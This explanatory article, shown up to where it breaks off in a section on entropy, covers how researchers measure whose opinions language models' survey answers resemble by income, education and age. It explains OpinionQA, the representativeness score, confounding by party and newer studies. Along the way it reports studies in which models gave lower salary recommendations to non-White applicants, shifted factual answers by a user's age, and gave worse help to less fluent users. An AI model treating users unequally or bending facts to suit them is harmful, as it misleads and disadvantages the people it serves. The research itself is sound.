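# Variation in language model opinions by income, age and education, and why it matters for developers and users

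## What a language model's opinion is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When researchers give the models multiple-choice questions from opinion polls, the answers tend to be closer to those of some groups of people than others, and the pattern varies with income, education and age. This claim goes back to a Stanford-led study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans. Two months later, *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), a news article from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, summarized the result as "wide variation in political and other leanings by income, age, education".

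Since 1972 pollsters have asked Americans whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. *Americans’ Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025), an essay from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that 34% now say that most people can be trusted. Pew interviewed 36,908 respondents between July 2023 and March 2024, according to its *Methodology*. The share who say most people can be trusted varies widely by education, income and age. It is 52% among people with a master's degree or higher, 44% among those with a bachelor's degree and about a quarter among those with a high school diploma or less. It rises from around one in five in households with an income under $30,000 to half in households at $150,000 or more, and from 26% among adults under 30 to 44% among those 65 and over.

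### How a model answers

A person answering the trust question may think of neighbours, colleagues or a time they were cheated before choosing. A language model receives text containing the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". It then calculates a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or single character) that could come next. In ordinary use, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Researchers with access to the probabilities can instead read those for "A" and "B" before a token is picked.

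Santurkar and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, with four answers from A ("a great deal") to D ("not at all"). The model is text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, with a line of context that casts it as a Democrat. It returns the probabilities as natural logarithms: −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B, −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. Raising *e* to each of these powers turns them back into probabilities of about 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and almost zero for C and D. Dividing each by their total, so that the four add up to one, gives 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and roughly two chances in a million for C and D together. Santurkar and colleagues leave the survey's option of declining to answer out of this calculation and compare refusals separately.

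The resulting percentages are the model's opinion distribution on that question. A human group's opinion distribution is the share of its members who chose each answer, after pollsters give more weight to the kinds of people the survey underrepresented. Researchers can then calculate how far apart the two distributions are.

A survey percentage shows how a group of people is divided, while a model's percentage shows how often a single program would give an answer. If 52% of people with a master's degree say that most people can be trusted, most individuals in the group will still keep to their own answer. Pew asked about 4,000 people the trust question in 2020 and again in 2025, and three quarters gave the same answer both times. A model with 52% on the trusting answer would give it in about half of all fresh runs, and someone who asks only once cannot tell whether the model had put 52% or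 99% on the answer they see. This matters when comparing models with people. A model at 99% would match the most common answer among holders of a master's degree but represent the group poorly, since nearly half of its members did not give that answer.

The probabilities depend on how the developers trained the model. They make a base model by having it predict each next token in an enormous body of text from libraries, websites and news reports, and adjusting it after each prediction. Stanford HAI puts the amount at 250 billion words for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch. The probabilities a base model gives "A" and "B" therefore reflect what tends to follow such a question in that kind of text. This training doesn't reward the model for being helpful, or even for answering, so it may well continue a survey question with another survey question.

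Developers make a feedback-tuned model by training a base model further on people's judgements. They hire annotators to mark answers as good or bad, or to write good answers themselves, and the training makes answers like the favoured ones more probable. Deployed chatbots are feedback-tuned. The annotators may think they are judging clarity or politeness, but their own opinions can also enter the model, as can the preferences of the company that employs them. Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of base models and feedback-tuned models were closest to those of different groups, so a statement about "language models" in general may hold for only one kind.

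### What the word "opinion" claims

None of this requires a model to believe anything about whether people deserve trust. Santurkar and colleagues write in a footnote that "we do not view LMs as having their own opinions", and that the models reflect the opinions of the humans involved in designing them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Under what they call a behavioural definition, a model has an ideology if it expresses relatively stable patterns of positions in response to repeated political questions, and if those patterns fit on the scales that political scientists use for people. They compare this with the study of roll-call votes, in which scholars place a senator on the left or the right from the votes alone, without judging what the senator privately believes.

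The footnote's claim about where a model's opinions come from could be false in a given case. A model might favour an answer because of how the prompt is laid out, and then the answer reflects nobody's opinion. The behavioural definition makes no claim about origins, but it does require stability, which researchers can test.

Tests of whether a model answers consistently have so far given different results depending on what the researchers varied. Aldahoul and colleagues gave models the same prompt repeatedly, with the software set to favour the most probable answer, and found almost perfect agreement between runs. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models ten questions about values, including the trust question, under 30 sets of instructions that differed in tone and in minor wording, such as "an average person" or "a typical individual".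 For each model and question, they added the variation from random draws to the variation from rewording and divided the sum by the spread between models. On the trust question, the result exceeded one for five of the twelve models, so a single answer from one of those five is weak evidence of how that model differs from the rest. Averaging over many questions would reduce some of this noise, but it would not correct for wording that pushes most answers in the same direction.

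Consistent answers would not establish a belief either. One reason, given in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), is that models can often recognise which trait a standard questionnaire item measures from its text, and may answer consistently for that reason, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. People have motives for keeping their views consistent, such as discomfort at contradicting themselves, loyalty to a party or concern for their reputation, but Aldahoul and colleagues point out that models face none of these pressures. They conclude that a model has a separate distribution of answers for each role and set of instructions that a prompt may contain, rather than a single underlying ideology that a survey could uncover.

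### Default, role-played and personalized answers

A default answer is the answer a model gives when the prompt doesn't say whom to speak for or who is asking. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, when asked with no such context, assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, then the US president. Other studies use "default" prompts that include more context than the label suggests. Nguyen and Ahmad told the model that it was a human being even in their most neutral instructions.

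A language model gives a role-played answer when the prompt tells it to respond as a member of a stated group. One persona in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) is a married man over 65, born in western Europe, with higher education, a professional or managerial job and no religion. When asked whether children suffer if their mothers work, the model's answer for this persona includes the line "My education encourages a nuanced view" and goes on to favour working mothers. This is how the model portrays an educated older man, and only a comparison with real men of that description can show whether the portrayal is accurate.

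To personalize an answer, a model must know or infer something about the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that models can deduce a person's age, education and socio-economic status from details such as location and hobbies, and can answer accordingly. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), the Chinese model Qwen-3-Max began its answers about border control with facts about enforcement for some users and about geography for others. The users who got enforcement facts first had an average age of 39, and the others 21. The groups also differed in sex, with 51% women in the older group and 64% in the younger, so age may not explain the whole difference.

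A finding about one of these kinds of answer can't be assumed to hold for another. Suppose a model's default answer to the trust question resembles that of people with postgraduate degrees, but the model can also imitate someone who left school at 16 fairly well when prompted to. If a user mentions having left school at 16 and asks whether people can be trusted, the model might give its default answer, or it might lean towards the opinion it associates with such users. Neither of the earlier results shows which it will do, because imitating a person is a different task from answering that person's question.

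### What "skew" means

Skew is a difference between groups in how close a model's default answers are to theirs. If a model assigns 50% to "most people can be trusted", it is two percentage points from people with a master's degree or higher, six from those with a bachelor's degree and about 25 from those with a high school diploma or less. Changing the model's figure to 25% would only reverse the skew. No figure would remove it, because on a question with two answers, a model cannot be equally far from three groups if each group chose a given answer at a different rate.

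The word "opinion" does not imply a fault. "Bias" is more common, but Aldahoul and colleagues avoid it in its political sense because statistical bias is the distance between an estimate and the truth. Political neutrality has no agreed definition that could serve as that truth. Santurkar and colleagues also do not judge which groups a model ought to resemble.

Skew is different from prejudice against a group, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a request for a salary recommendation to the end of real conversations between people and chatbots, then gave them to two models. With the same job and qualifications in the request, the models recommended lower salaries to non-White applicants than to White ones. That is unequal treatment, regardless of which group's survey answers the models match. Reducing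 a skew can even introduce prejudice. Santurkar and colleagues observe that matching some groups more closely could mean matching racist views.

Factual error is a separate problem. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* defines hallucination as output that reads fluently but departs from the input or from the facts. Whether most people can be trusted has no factually correct answer, and Silver and colleagues remark that distrust can be a rational response to a hard life. But the share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted is a matter of fact, and a model that put it at 60% would be wrong. Some answers that look like skew are factual errors. Kearney and colleagues also asked models factual questions on politically charged topics such as climate change, and found them more likely to shift towards conservative answers for older people and liberal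 ones for younger people. If such a shift changes a yes to a no, either the older or the younger user has received a false answer.

Finally, some users get worse answers than others. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that every model it tested did worse for people with less education, weaker English or both, and that the gap was widest for people with both. The problem persists in later models. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help into about 191,000 versions of differing fluency and gave them to 34 models that anyone can download. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. This difference in the quality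 of help is separate from skew, which concerns whose views an answer resembles. The two are easy to confuse because a person with little schooling may fare badly on both. But a developer could give that person help as good as anyone's without changing the model's default answer to the trust question.

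## How closeness between a model and a group is measured

Comparing a model with a group on one question requires the percentage of each one's answers that went to each option, and a formula for how far apart the two sets of percentages are. Showing that a model is generally closer to richer people than to poorer ones also requires many questions on many subjects, answered by people who have stated their income. Santurkar and colleagues took such questions and answers from the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 US adults who repeatedly answer Pew's surveys. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 of the panel's polls, along with the respondents' answers. Researchers were still using both the questions and the scoring formula in 2026.

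### The questions and the groups

The polls ran between April 2017 and July 2021 and had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents each. Their subjects include guns, driverless vehicles, race, privacy, family life and economic inequality. Pew pilots its questions in focus groups and interviews, so Santurkar and colleagues edited the wording as little as they could. They rewrote questions that referred to an earlier one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

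The researchers sorted respondents into 60 groups based on twelve traits they had reported. There are four age groups (18–29, 30–49, 50–64 and 65 or over), six levels of education from "less than high school" to "postgraduate", and five brackets of family income from under $30,000 to $100,000 or more. The other traits include race, religion and political party. Each person belongs to one group per trait, so a retired teacher's answers might count towards the figures for people aged 65 or over, for postgraduates and for the $50,000–$75,000 bracket.

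The opinions in OpinionQA are now at least five years old. Its last poll was the panel's 92nd, and Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes the 198th, from August 2026. When researchers compare a recent model with OpinionQA, part of any gap may be because people have since changed their minds, especially on questions like whether there should have been more restrictions during the coronavirus outbreak.

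### From the prompt to percentages

The prompt for a default answer lists the options in the order Pew used. Santurkar and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and they could not always get a probability for every letter. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens, and AI21 Labs' returned only 10. If a letter was missing, they gave it the highest probability it could have had while still being left out of the results.

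Each model assigned an average of at least 30% of its probability to the answer letters, and feedback-tuned models assigned much more. For some base models, an opinion distribution may therefore describe less than half of what the model would have written, scaled up to 100%.

Refusals don't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", so Santurkar and colleagues measured them separately, dividing the probability of the refusal letter by the total probability of all the letters. Leaving refusals out of the distance made little difference, since feedback-tuned models gave refusing a probability as low as 1–2%.

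Recent chatbots refuse to answer more often. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, and let them reply in ordinary text. Refusal rates ranged from about 1% for one Mistral model to 21% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare the models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight that at least one model had refused all 20 times, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. If social groups disagree more on such questions, dropping them will make the skew look smaller than it is.

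### A distance that respects the order of the answers

Suppose everyone in a group says easy access to guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence. One model puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and another puts all of it on "not at all". The first model is closer to the group, but many standard measures of the difference between two distributions would rate both as equally far away, because they ignore how close each answer is to the group's. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes two of the best-known measures, the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, a poor fit for scales on which neighbouring answers mean similar things.

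Santurkar and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the share of probability moved multiplied by the number of options it moves, so moving a tenth of the probability by one option counts as 0.1. When the options are ordered, the distance can be calculated by finding, for each option, the share of each distribution that falls on that option or an earlier one. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares.

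On a question with N options, the distance can't exceed N − 1, which is what it costs to move everything from one end of the scale to the other. Dividing by N − 1 puts all questions on the same footing, and subtracting the result from one turns a distance into a measure of closeness. The representativeness score is the average over all the questions:

**score = average of (1 − distance ÷ (N − 1))**

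A score of 1 means the two distributions match on every question, and a score of 0 means they are at opposite ends on every question.

Some questions list a middle option, such as "neither good nor bad", last. The researchers moved it to the middle of the scale, so "very good", "neither" and "very bad" count as 1, 1.5 and 2. Other questions have options with no order. For those, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the group's shares for each option. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on public opinion in Asia, keeps the 2023 formula and also reports two measures that ignore order.

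### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe one question with four ordered options.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Postgraduates | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| High school or less | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The model's running totals are 0.99, 1 and 1, and the postgraduates' are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. The differences are 0.49, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.74. Dividing by three gives about 0.25, so the score is 0.75.

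For people with a high school education or less, the running totals are 0.25, 0.55 and 0.80. These differ from the model's totals by 0.74, 0.45 and 0.20, which add up to 1.39. Dividing by three gives 0.46, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.54. On this question, the model skews towards postgraduates by about 0.22.

Only half of the postgraduates chose the option that the model almost always gives, but the model scores 0.75 with them because most of the others chose the option next to it. The score is therefore not the share of a group that agrees with the model. A model can also score highly without favouring any answer. One that gave each option a probability of 0.25 would also score 0.75 with the postgraduates, and 0.97 with the less educated group.

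The calculation treats every step on the scale as the same size, but the gap between "a great deal" and "a fair amount" may be smaller or larger than the gap between "not too much" and "not at all". *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) advises caution for this reason. In the example, counting the first step for half as much as the others would raise the scores to 0.80 and 0.59 and hardly change the skew. Unequal steps could matter more on a question where two groups differ mainly over one step.

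### How close is close?

A score of 0.75 is hard to judge without knowing how close people are to one another. In the example, the distance between the two groups is 0.65, which gives a score of 0.78. The postgraduates are therefore slightly closer to people with at most a high school education than to the model, even though the model is skewed towards postgraduates.

Santurkar and colleagues made two comparisons of this kind with real data. They first scored each of the 60 groups against the US population as a whole, and every group was closer to it than any of the nine models was. This test slightly favors the groups, because each is part of the population and so is partly compared with itself.

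The OpinionQA study also scored opposed groups against each other on a single contentious topic. Most models were about as close to the general population as agnostic and Orthodox people are to each other on abortion, or Democrats and Republicans on climate change. These comparisons are uneven because a model's score averages all 1,498 questions, many of them on subjects that divide people much less, while OpinionQA has 41 questions on climate and only four on abortion.

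Differences between groups are safer to interpret than the scores themselves. Wightman and colleagues recalculated their results 5,000 times, each time drawing new samples from the respondents and the models' answers. The overall scores changed noticeably, partly because a model's most common answer to a question was sometimes different, but the gaps between social groups were stable. They conclude that a model's score for a group "does not carry much meaning" by itself.

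#### Comparing a model with the most common answer

A model that nearly always gives one answer may still be giving a group's modal (most common) answer. To test for this, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the group's distribution by raising each answer's share to the power of 1,000 and rescaling the results to add up to one, which leaves practically everything on the most common answer. They did this for political groups and found that text-davinci-003 was close to the modal views of liberals and moderates but much less close to their actual spread of views.

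In the invented example, the modal answer is option 1 for postgraduates and option 2 for people with high school or less. Compared with these answers, the model would score almost 1 for postgraduates and 0.67 for the less educated group. The skew grows from 0.22 to 0.33, though nobody's opinion has changed. The similarity score between the two groups also falls, from 0.78 to 0.67, because sharpening replaces all the less educated group's answers with option 2, which only 30% of them chose.

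Some later tests use only the most common answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares college graduates with people who have a high school education or less on 156 OpinionQA questions, chosen because the two groups' majority answers fall on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. It acknowledges that this kind of evaluation may make the groups seem more different than their full distributions of answers would. Such a test can show which side a model takes where the groups disagree, but the size of the gap does not apply to opinions in general.

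### Consistency across topics

A model may be close to the rich on some subjects and to the poor on others, and an average over 1,498 questions could hide this. Santurkar and colleagues therefore sorted the questions into 23 topics and recalculated the scores for each. For each trait, such as education, they identified the group with the highest overall score, giving each topic equal weight. The model's consistency is the share of topics on which that group also scores highest. If a model was closest to postgraduates overall and on 14 of the 23 topics, its consistency for education would be 14 divided by 23, or 0.61.

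Most of the models had fairly low consistency. Even those closest to liberals overall were closest to conservatives on religion. But the measure is strict, because it counts only which group is closest. If a model is closest to postgraduates overall but slightly closer to college graduates on one topic, that topic lowers its consistency as much as if it had been closest to people who never finished high school. Santurkar and colleagues show the ratio of the best group's score to the worst group's for each topic, which helps distinguish a near tie from a real reversal. Consistency is also hard to compare across traits, because a model with no pattern would match its overall closest group on about a quarter of topics for age, which has four groups, but only about a sixth for education, which has six.

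### What a score "by income" leaves out

A score by income compares the model with everyone in each income bracket, but people in different brackets differ in more than income. Those with higher incomes have more education on average, and education is correlated with party. Pew Research Center's *Party affiliation fact sheet* reports that Americans with a four-year degree tend to be Democrats or lean Democratic. According to YouGov, this "diploma divide" has widened over the past two decades, especially among White Americans. Age and religion are also related to these traits.

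The overlap between education and party also changes from year to year. Pew Research Center's *NPORS Party ID, Education 2 Way, No College Degree*, which charts its annual reference surveys, shows that adults without a degree favoured the Democrats by 48% to 45% in 2021, when the last OpinionQA poll took place. They favoured the Republicans by 50% to 40% in 2025, but by only 45% to 43% in 2026. An unchanged model with a purely partisan skew could therefore seem to gain or lose an education skew between surveys.

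The next table uses invented figures to show why this matters for interpreting a score. In it, 70% of postgraduates and 40% of people with a high school education or less are Democrats, and the rest are Republicans.

| Group | Score with model A | Score with model B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, postgraduate | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Democrats, high school or less | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Republicans, postgraduate | 0.60 | 0.74 |
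| Republicans, high school or less | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| **All postgraduates** | **0.74** | **0.74** |
| **All with high school or less** | **0.68** | **0.68** |

A report by education would show the same skew of 0.06 for both models. Within each party, model A has no education skew whatever. It is closer to Democrats, and postgraduates are more often Democrats. With model B the whole skew remains when party is held fixed, and party makes no difference. (The last two rows are weighted averages of the rows above. This is exact if researchers score each person separately, but a score based on a group's pooled answers can come out higher, because opposite differences within the group partly cancel.)

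Someone who only wants to know how far a model is from people with little schooling can use the bottom row, where the two models are equally far. A developer trying to reduce the gap needs the rows above, because recruiting more annotators who left school early would probably do little to reduce model A's gap if they were all Democrats.

Holding party fixed can also make a comparison unfair by understating how much education matters. If going to college leads some people to change party, part of the difference in opinion that comes from party is an effect of education, and holding party fixed removes it.

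#### Separating the traits

Because the Pew data include individual answers, researchers can form narrower groups. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) combined traits in six pairs, such as education with income and age with party, and obtained 169 groups with at least 30 respondents each. Education with party, the pair in the table above, was not one of the six pairs, but the data would allow it.

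This approach soon leaves too few respondents in each group. In a group of 30 respondents, a share of 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Crossing education, income, age, religion and party would produce 5,760 groups, more than the number of respondents in nine of the 15 polls.

Regression avoids the problem by using data from everyone to estimate each trait's contribution. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) applied it to role-played answers, entering party, income, education, age and religion together. Party was a significant predictor of a model's error in four of six regressions, and family income in none. Default answers may show a different pattern, but the result is a reason to check whether an apparent difference by income comes from other traits.

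Wightman and colleagues also used reweighting to test whether models are closer to some European countries merely because of who lives there. They gave more weight to respondents whose traits were unusual for their country, until each country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits. The differences between countries barely shrank, so the mix of residents explains little of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the standard deviation of the countries' average scores fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The same method could equalize income and religion between education groups. But their published scores by education and by income still take one trait at a time, so the uncertainty in the table above also applies to those scores.

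### Other ways to compare models with people

Wightman and colleagues compared models with individual respondents instead of using the Wasserstein distance. They took each model's most frequent answer, counted how many steps it was from each respondent's answer, and averaged the result over questions and then over the members of a group. Scoring individuals makes regression and reweighting straightforward. But no model can score perfectly with a group whose members disagree, and a model that keeps to the middle of the scale scores well with almost everyone. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often chose the midpoint, had the two highest overall scores. The researchers found that people's own tendency to give extreme answers did not explain the main differences between social groups.

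Another approach places models and voters on a single line. Aldahoul and colleagues took 46 policy questions that 60,000 American voters had answered, and used principal components analysis to find the weighted combination of answers on which voters differ most. This combination gives each voter and model a position on the line, and a group's position is the average of its members'. Strong Democrats are at about −3 and strong Republicans at about +4.2. Unlike the representativeness score, this method shows the direction in which a model differs from a group. But the line captures only 32% of the variation in voters' answers, and it mainly reflects partisan differences. If older and younger people disagree about something that has little to do with party, little of that disagreement will show in their positions on the line.

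Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, compared models' answers with those of different age groups. They used the World Values Survey, which covers 13 categories such as religious values and trust. For each question, they calculated the average answer of six age groups in each of 62 countries, and of each of six models across eight versions of the prompt. They then used principal components analysis to reduce each category to three dimensions, and ranked the age groups in each country from closest to the model to farthest. If the rank number rises steadily with age, the model is closest to the youngest group.

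Rankings are easy to read across 13 categories, but they don't show how large the differences are. The closest age group ranks first whether it is much closer to the model than the others or only slightly closer, and even if the model is far from all six, as Liu and colleagues found on some questions. Averages hide how answers are spread. A group split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" has the same average as one in which everyone chooses the middle answer, so a model that always gave the middle answer would appear to match both.

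## Differences by income, education and age, and their causes

The best-known results on income and education date from 2023 and concern models that their makers have since replaced. Santurkar and colleagues scored the default answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, ranging from 350 million to 178 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All nine matched the American public less closely than did the least typical of the 60 groups in the survey data. Training on human feedback made the match worse for OpenAI's models. The feedback-tuned text-davinci-003 matched the general population less closely than davinci, a base model of the same size.

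### Income

The base models' opinions were closest to those of people on low incomes, while those of OpenAI's feedback-tuned models were closest to those of people on high incomes. AI21 Labs' only feedback-tuned model in the study, j1-grande-v2-beta, scored much like the base models. The skew towards people on high incomes therefore appeared only in OpenAI's models, and the 2023 results give no reason to expect it in every model trained on feedback.

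The income result is hard to interpret for two reasons. Santurkar and colleagues shaded their charts on a separate scale for each model, so a strong contrast in colour may represent a small difference in score. The models that differed on income also differed on other traits. The base models were closest to poorer people, but also to moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics, while OpenAI's feedback-tuned models were closest to richer people, but also to liberals and the non-religious. Scores calculated for one trait at a time can't show how much of this is due to income.

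Later work adds little to these findings. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on attitudes to environmental and social investing, cites research in which models' default answers disproportionately matched the preferences of young people with high incomes. Most of that difference disappeared when the prompt described a particular person. This agrees with the 2023 result for feedback-tuned models, but covers a much narrower area than the 1,498 questions behind that result, which ranged from guns to family life.

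A model can also appear to favor the rich when it is responding to something else that correlates with income. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) had models from three providers rank texts by writers whose income, education and age were known. Google's Gemini ranked disproportionately many texts by writers in the highest income bracket near the top. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for topic, length, sentiment and similar features, so the model was probably responding to what richer people write about and how they write it. Ranking texts is a different task from answering a survey, but an apparent preference for the rich in survey answers could also have another explanation.

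### Education

The pattern for education matches the one for income. Santurkar, quoted by Stanford HAI, said that the models trained on internet text alone lean towards "less educated, lower income, or conservative points of view", and that the newer models tuned with feedback lean the other way.

The evidence for differences by education is more consistent across topics than the evidence for differences by income. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were closest to the same education group on most topics, while most models in the study were closest to different groups on different topics. A few subjects on which graduates have unusual views are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

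Other researchers sometimes repeat the finding without distinguishing feedback-tuned models from base models. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, cite work from 2022 and write that language models default to the views of people with higher education and socioeconomic status. That fits the 2023 study's results for OpenAI's feedback-tuned models, but the study found the reverse for the base models.

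*Unveiling Biases in AI* (Becchetti and Solferino, 2025) reports a difference by education that is easy to misread. Becchetti and Solferino asked ChatGPT 30 times to place itself on a scale from 1 (far left) to 11 (far right). It averaged 4.65, slightly left of the centre at 6. They then asked it 16 questions from the European Social Survey, on inequality, civil rights, the environment and the size of government, and looked up where people who gave the same answers had placed themselves. The matching position averaged 2 among graduates and 1.28, almost the far left end, among non-graduates.

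Becchetti and Solferino conclude that ChatGPT's bias is larger for non-graduates (4.65 − 1.28 = 3.37) than for graduates (2.65). But each figure is the difference between two left–right positions. It would be the same whether many or very few non-graduates shared ChatGPT's answers, so the comparison can't show which group the answers are closer to. It does show that non-graduates have to be further left than graduates before they typically agree with ChatGPT.

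In the text-ranking experiment, the results for education were similar to those for income. Claude and Gemini both over-represented authors who had not finished high school, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the features of the texts. A smaller difference remained, with both models still under-representing authors whose education ended with high school. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* describes the associations with education and income as fragile and specific to each provider.

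### Age

In the 2023 study, people aged 65 or over had low scores with all nine models, both base and feedback-tuned. So did widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. The findings for older and widowed people may overlap, since widowed people tend to be old.

Liu and colleagues studied age using the World Values Survey, whose seventh wave had about 94,000 respondents. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the small open models Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and Google's FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2. For each of 13 categories of values, they ranked the six age groups by closeness to the model and fitted a straight line through the ranks. A slope of 1 means the youngest group is closest and each older group is further away than the last. A slope of −1 means the order is reversed, and a slope near 0 means closeness has no trend with age.

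For the United States, the slopes were positive in most categories, so the models were generally closer to younger people. Results for China were similar. Happiness and well-being was an exception in both countries, and the pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria. Liu and colleagues leave the reason for future work. Perhaps the models resemble young people from countries that produce a lot of online text, rather than young people in general. Or generations in Ethiopia and Nigeria may differ less from one another, in which case small chance differences would determine the ranks.

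The answers were not very stable across the eight versions of the prompt. On 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the versions produced answers centred on the same option or on neighbouring ones, but that is a loose test of stability when a scale may have only four options.

The two studies support each other on the main point because they used different surveys, models and measures of distance. Neither includes a model released after 2023. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) still relies on the OpinionQA study, published three and a half years earlier, for its description of people over 65 as among the groups least well represented in default answers. Its own experiment gives the model an age to adopt.

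Models can give answers closer to young people's without favouring young people in other tasks. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, models from all three providers over-represented authors aged 65 or over and under-represented those aged 25 to 34 when ranking texts. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for topic, length and sentiment, unlike the largest differences by income and education. The remaining differences may come from a property of older people's writing that the researchers did not measure.

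### Newer models compared with voters

The broadest comparison of recent models with people is Aldahoul and colleagues' study (August 2026 version) of 43 models, including GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the comparison with voters, the prompt asked the models to pretend to be a US voter. Without this instruction, some answers changed, but the overall political pattern was similar in the 33 models that still answered most questions.

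On the scale from strong Democrats to strong Republicans, every model was on the Democratic side. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B and Gemma 27B were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The least liberal models, two versions of Claude and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat and to the left of the average woman. Men were more conservative than women, and non-binary respondents were to the left of strong Democrats.

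In these results, Aldahoul and colleagues discuss only party and gender. We can't tell from a model's partisan position whether its answers are closer to those of graduates or of people who left school at 16. American graduates lean Democratic, so a left-leaning model's answers are probably somewhat closer to theirs, but this is a guess based on the correlation between education and party.

Giving a model a single position on a line also hides how much its position varies by topic. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each model separately on eight issues, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The table shows their results for three models on six of the issues in the 2022 survey.

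| | Abortion | Climate | Guns | Healthcare | Immigration | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.02 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| Mistral Large | −0.34 | −0.26 | 0.06 | −0.21 | −0.46 | 0.84 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.37 | 1.05 | −0.21 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o is at or to the left of strong Democrats on all six issues. Mistral Large is well to the left of strong Democrats on immigration but close to strong Republicans on policing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet is as conservative as a strong Republican on guns and as liberal as GPT-4o on healthcare. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

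The variance of the models' answers suggests that they are about as one-sided as strong partisans, despite their exceptions on particular issues. The study's abstract instead compares this mixture of strong positions to the views of moderate voters. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each voter's and each model's 46 answers. The variance is 1 for someone who splits evenly between the two sides and 0 for someone who always takes the same side. The median voter's variance was 0.79, which corresponds to about 73% of answers on one side. The models averaged 0.60 and strong partisans 0.61, or a little over 80% on one side.

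Searches of preprints in late 2026 found no breakdown of the newest models' default survey answers by income, education or age. Wightman and colleagues' European scores by education and income include Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic has since released newer models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna and has results for age and education, but these appear to describe how a model's output changes when the prompt specifies an age or level of schooling, rather than whose opinions the model gives by default.

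### Collapse to a single answer

A model's answers can become less like those of every group if it puts too much probability on one option. On most OpinionQA questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. People within a group rarely agree that much, even when they belong to the same political party.

Researchers measure this spread with entropy. They multiply each option's share of the answers by the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share, and add up the results. With four options, the highest entropy is 2 bits, when each option gets a quarter of the answers. A group whose answers split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% has an entropy of about 1.65 bits. A model whose answers split 99% to 1% between two of the options has an entropy of about 0.08 bits.

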